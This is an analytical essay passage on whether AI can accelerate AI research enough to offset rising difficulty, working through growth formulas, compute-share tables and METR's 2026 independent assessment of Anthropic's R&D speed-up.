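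Growth can continue at the current rate only if every essential input keeps up, so each one that forecasters overlook lowers the odds. If four inputs each have a 90% chance of keeping up until 2030, and the chances are independent, the chance that all four do is 66%. Two overlooked inputs with the same chance would reduce it to 53%. The true figure is higher because the inputs aren't independent. A company that invests heavily in chips, for example, will usually invest in power as well. There are unknown solutions as well as unknown obstacles, but a solution helps only if it addresses the particular input that runs short and arrives before the shortage changes the trend.

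## Whether AI can speed up AI research enough to offset rising difficulty

Shortages of chips, power and money would matter less if researchers found new methods faster, and AI might help them do so. Bloom and colleagues showed that steady progress usually takes more and more research effort, which in most fields means hiring more people. But AI can do some of the work in AI research, so each improvement may help researchers find the next one. If this effect is strong enough, progress could speed up even as ideas get harder to find.

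People often call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. In a July 2026 note, two METR researchers write that some people use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI. Others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential, or for development that no longer needs people.

### How the feedback works

Economists describe the feedback with a short formula. Let $S$ be the algorithmic efficiency of AI software, for running models as well as training them, and let $R$ be research effort. The growth rate of $S$ is then

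$$g \propto R^{a} S^{-b}$$

The exponent $a$ measures the return to effort. If $a$ is 0.5, four times as much effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent $b$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ rises in proportion to $S$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $S^{a-b}$. Progress speeds up if $a$ is larger than $b$ and slows down if $a$ is smaller. The table assumes that $b$ is 0.5 and that the first doubling of $S$ takes six months.

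| Return to effort, $a$ | Change in growth rate with each doubling of $S$ | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Rises by about 7% | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | None | 5 years |
| 0.4 | Falls by about 7% | 7 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and an infinite series of them would take only about seven and a half years. Real software would reach some limit before then, so the formula is not a realistic forecast that far ahead.

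The three cases look similar at first. The first two doublings take 11.6 months in the top row and 12.4 months in the bottom row, a difference too small for any current measure of AI progress to detect.

Full automation can produce large gains even if feedback falls short of the break-even point, because it would raise research effort all at once. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argue that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If effort rose 100-fold and $a$ were 0.4, software would at first improve 6.3 times as fast as before. The pace would then drop by about 7% with each doubling, returning to the old rate after about 27 doublings, or roughly six years. At the old rate, software would have doubled only 12 times in that period.

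That calculation assumes research effort depends only on researchers. AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and a company can't copy chips the way it copies software.

### What past progress implies about the returns

It is hard to measure $a$ and $b$ separately, but a period of steady growth reveals their ratio. If efficiency has grown at a constant rate while effort also grew, the benefit of the extra effort must have exactly cancelled the rising difficulty. This gives

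$$\frac{a}{b} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } S}{\text{growth rate of } R}$$

So $a$ is larger than $b$ if software efficiency has grown faster than the effort behind it. Eth and Davidson, who measure effort by the number of human researchers, conclude that it probably has.

The efficiency figures come from several fields. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For machine translation it halved every four to six months, and for language models about every eight months. The cost of running language models of equal quality halved about every 3.6 months, although part of that came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Forethought picks a value between these two language-model figures and assumes that efficiency doubles every six months, or quadruples each year. The number of AI researchers has surely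 not quadrupled every year, so on this measure the ratio is well above 1.

The estimate based on AI's record may be too high, because people study the algorithms that have improved. Eth and Davidson cite a broad survey of algorithms in which nearly half of the families had barely become more efficient on very large problems over several decades. An AI system working on such a family would gain little from its effort.

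Compute is a more serious problem for the estimate. Suppose that effort combines research labour $L$ with compute for experiments $K$, and that compute's share is $c$:

$$R = L^{1-c} K^{c}$$

A larger $c$ weakens the case for acceleration in two ways. First, compute has grown much faster than the workforce, so past effort grew faster than a count of researchers suggests, which lowers the estimate of $a/b$. Second, if the supply of compute stays fixed while AI takes over the research, only the labour part of effort can grow with $S$, so progress speeds up only if $(1-c)\,a/b$ is above 1.

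The table shows both effects. It uses the six-month doubling time and, purely as an illustration, a research workforce that grows by 50% a year. Its compute figure comes from World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which cites Epoch AI as saying that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022.

| Compute's share of research effort | Implied $a/b$ | Strength of the feedback with compute fixed |
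|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The feedback breaks even when compute's share is about 45% if efficiency doubles every six months, or about 35% if it doubles every eight. Nobody knows the true share well enough to say whether it is above or below these values. The record of fast progress is therefore compatible with either runaway acceleration or a slowdown, depending on how much of that progress came from experiments.

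The formula also rests on the generous assumption that labour can replace compute indefinitely. A thousand extra AI researchers add very little if they are all waiting for the same chips. If experiments and researchers have to grow together, fixed compute would stop the feedback whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of that quality, and each training run can take less time. This helps a lot when small experiments are informative, but less if the most valuable improvements only show up in very large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, because a test at that scale still uses the same number of operations. Eth and Davidson also point out that hardware wouldn't stay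 fixed, and any growth in it would speed up progress further.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by Cunningham and eight co-authors, breaks the feedback into a chain of effects and tries to estimate each one. Two of the nine researchers, writing for METR, call its numerical estimates "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the link from better models to faster progress in algorithms the most uncertain part of the chain. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data or compute and models that improve mainly at research and development. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, though they don't predict one. The present data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

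Ramez Naam is much more sceptical and argues that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. On the table's scale, that would put its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. This could be right about 2026 but may not hold later, because people still do much of the research. If AI supplies a share $\varphi$ of the effort, only that share grows with $S$, and the strength of the feedback is $\varphi\, a/b$. With $a/b$ at 1.2 and AI supplying 15% of the effort, the strength is 0.18, within Naam's range. At 90% it is 1.08, just above break-even. More automation alone could therefore raise the feedback above break-even, but only if $a/b$, after allowing for compute, is already above 1.

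### How much AI helps researchers now

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) estimates from this that coding agents have at least doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. In one simple economic model, if coding accounts for a third of the work and becomes eight times as productive, total output is multiplied by $8^{1/3} = 2$. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that code has not become wordier, although AI systems can easily produce more code than a job needs. Kwa says others at METR disagree with the estimate.

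Anthropic's employees report a far higher figure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The numbers came partly from informal Slack polls, and Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence.

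Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company's progress would speed up by much less. With $a$ at 0.6 and labour making up half of research effort, twelvefold labour raises the growth rate of software by a factor of $12^{0.3}$, or about 2.1. A researcher can therefore be right that daily work has changed enormously even if the company is progressing only about twice as fast.

AI systems seem to contribute much less when they work alone. METR looked at the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours for each further 1% gain, and two leading contributors said most of their time had gone into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the optimised program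 from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each for compute. AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest by then.

One reason may be that models make the easy improvements and then get stuck. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that reaches only the lower branches clears them quickly, and people still have to pick the rest. In this analogy, each new model that reaches a little higher brings a burst of improvements. The total gain might be large, but progress would keep accelerating only if each burst helped developers build a model that reached far enough to bring another burst at least as large.

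### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence about a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work but gets free use of their models.

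Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

The main public support for the idea that AI can speed up AI research enough to offset rising difficulty is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

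METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. Compute still contributed to progress, but its growth didn't speed up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so on this estimate AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards. OpenAI credits automation with only a smaller part of its own faster pretraining gains in 2026, so an acceleration at one developer need not come mainly from AI.

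Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR also tentatively found that no major bottleneck, including compute for experiments, would arise in the next 12 months.

The result deserves extra weight because it surprised the people who produced it. According to the blog thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on the subject, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They had good reason for doubt because, with diminishing returns, progress can double without faster growth in compute only if some other input rises a great deal.

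### How firm the doubling is

The figure of 1.9 depends on how the analysis is done. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable treatments of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower number. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a correction and 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores understate what its models can do. METR also says Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its later growth look faster by comparison.

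Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. thezvi notes that the released models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change of pace before or after it. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document Anthropic published with that model, gave an estimate of 1.7 when it left out the newest internal models. The estimate rests on so little data that adding a few models moved it by 0.2.

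AI should also help most with well-specified tasks, because it can try many changes to the training and keep the ones that raise the score. Progress on work that calls for judgment may have sped up less. But the measured speedup could also be too low, because METR found signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that the index had at times understated the models' practical impact.

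Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. But it let METR publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on the missing material. Publishing everything might not have settled the question, since researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen the evidence were unsure how to combine it.

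Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's, even though the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and stood to benefit from looking fast. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

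METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In September Anthropic still had not found a sustained doubling, and the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes Anthropic's estimates and METR saw several more weeks of data on newer models. With the threshold set at exactly two, a small difference in measurement looks like a disagreement about whether research has sped up dramatically.

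Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it's hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details would show other developers how to go faster. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy. A comparison of what researchers achieve with and without AI would be more useful than another estimate from the same index.

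### What faster research could offset

If compute grows no faster than before, methods would have to contribute more than twice as much to double the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues attributed about 0.27 points of the yearly rise in their capability score to compute and 0.30 to better methods. For the score to rise 1.9 times as fast with the same contribution from compute, methods would have to add about 0.81 points a year, 2.7 times as much as before.

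| Growth in training compute | From compute | From methods, old pace | From methods, 2.7 times the old pace | Total, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.57 to 1.08 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.97 |
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.30 to 0.81 |

On these figures, faster progress in methods would more than offset a complete halt in the growth of training compute. A gain in methods of about 40% would offset a slowdown in compute growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold. The bottom row is the least believable, because some gains from methods depend on larger training runs. The table also applies one company's result to a field-wide trend.

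METR's study can't show whether the faster pace will last or rise further. A company that gives all its researchers a much better tool will speed up once, and for about a year this would look the same as the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd extends Anthropic's data on automation and gets AI leading most of the company's research by mid-2027. Both extrapolations extend short, very recent trends past the point where the easy tasks run out, which is where the apple-picking model predicts that progress will get harder. If progress is still only twice as fast once AI does most of the work, the feedback is probably below break-even. A rise to three or four times the old pace, with no faster growth in compute, would be strong evidence that the feedback is above break-even.

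The public capability index offers an earlier check. It has risen by about 15 points a year since late 2024, and it should include the unreleased models in METR's data as Anthropic releases them. If Anthropic's models kept improving at 1.9 times that rate, their scores would rise about 14 points in six months instead of 7 or 8. That difference is larger than the usual error in a single model's score.
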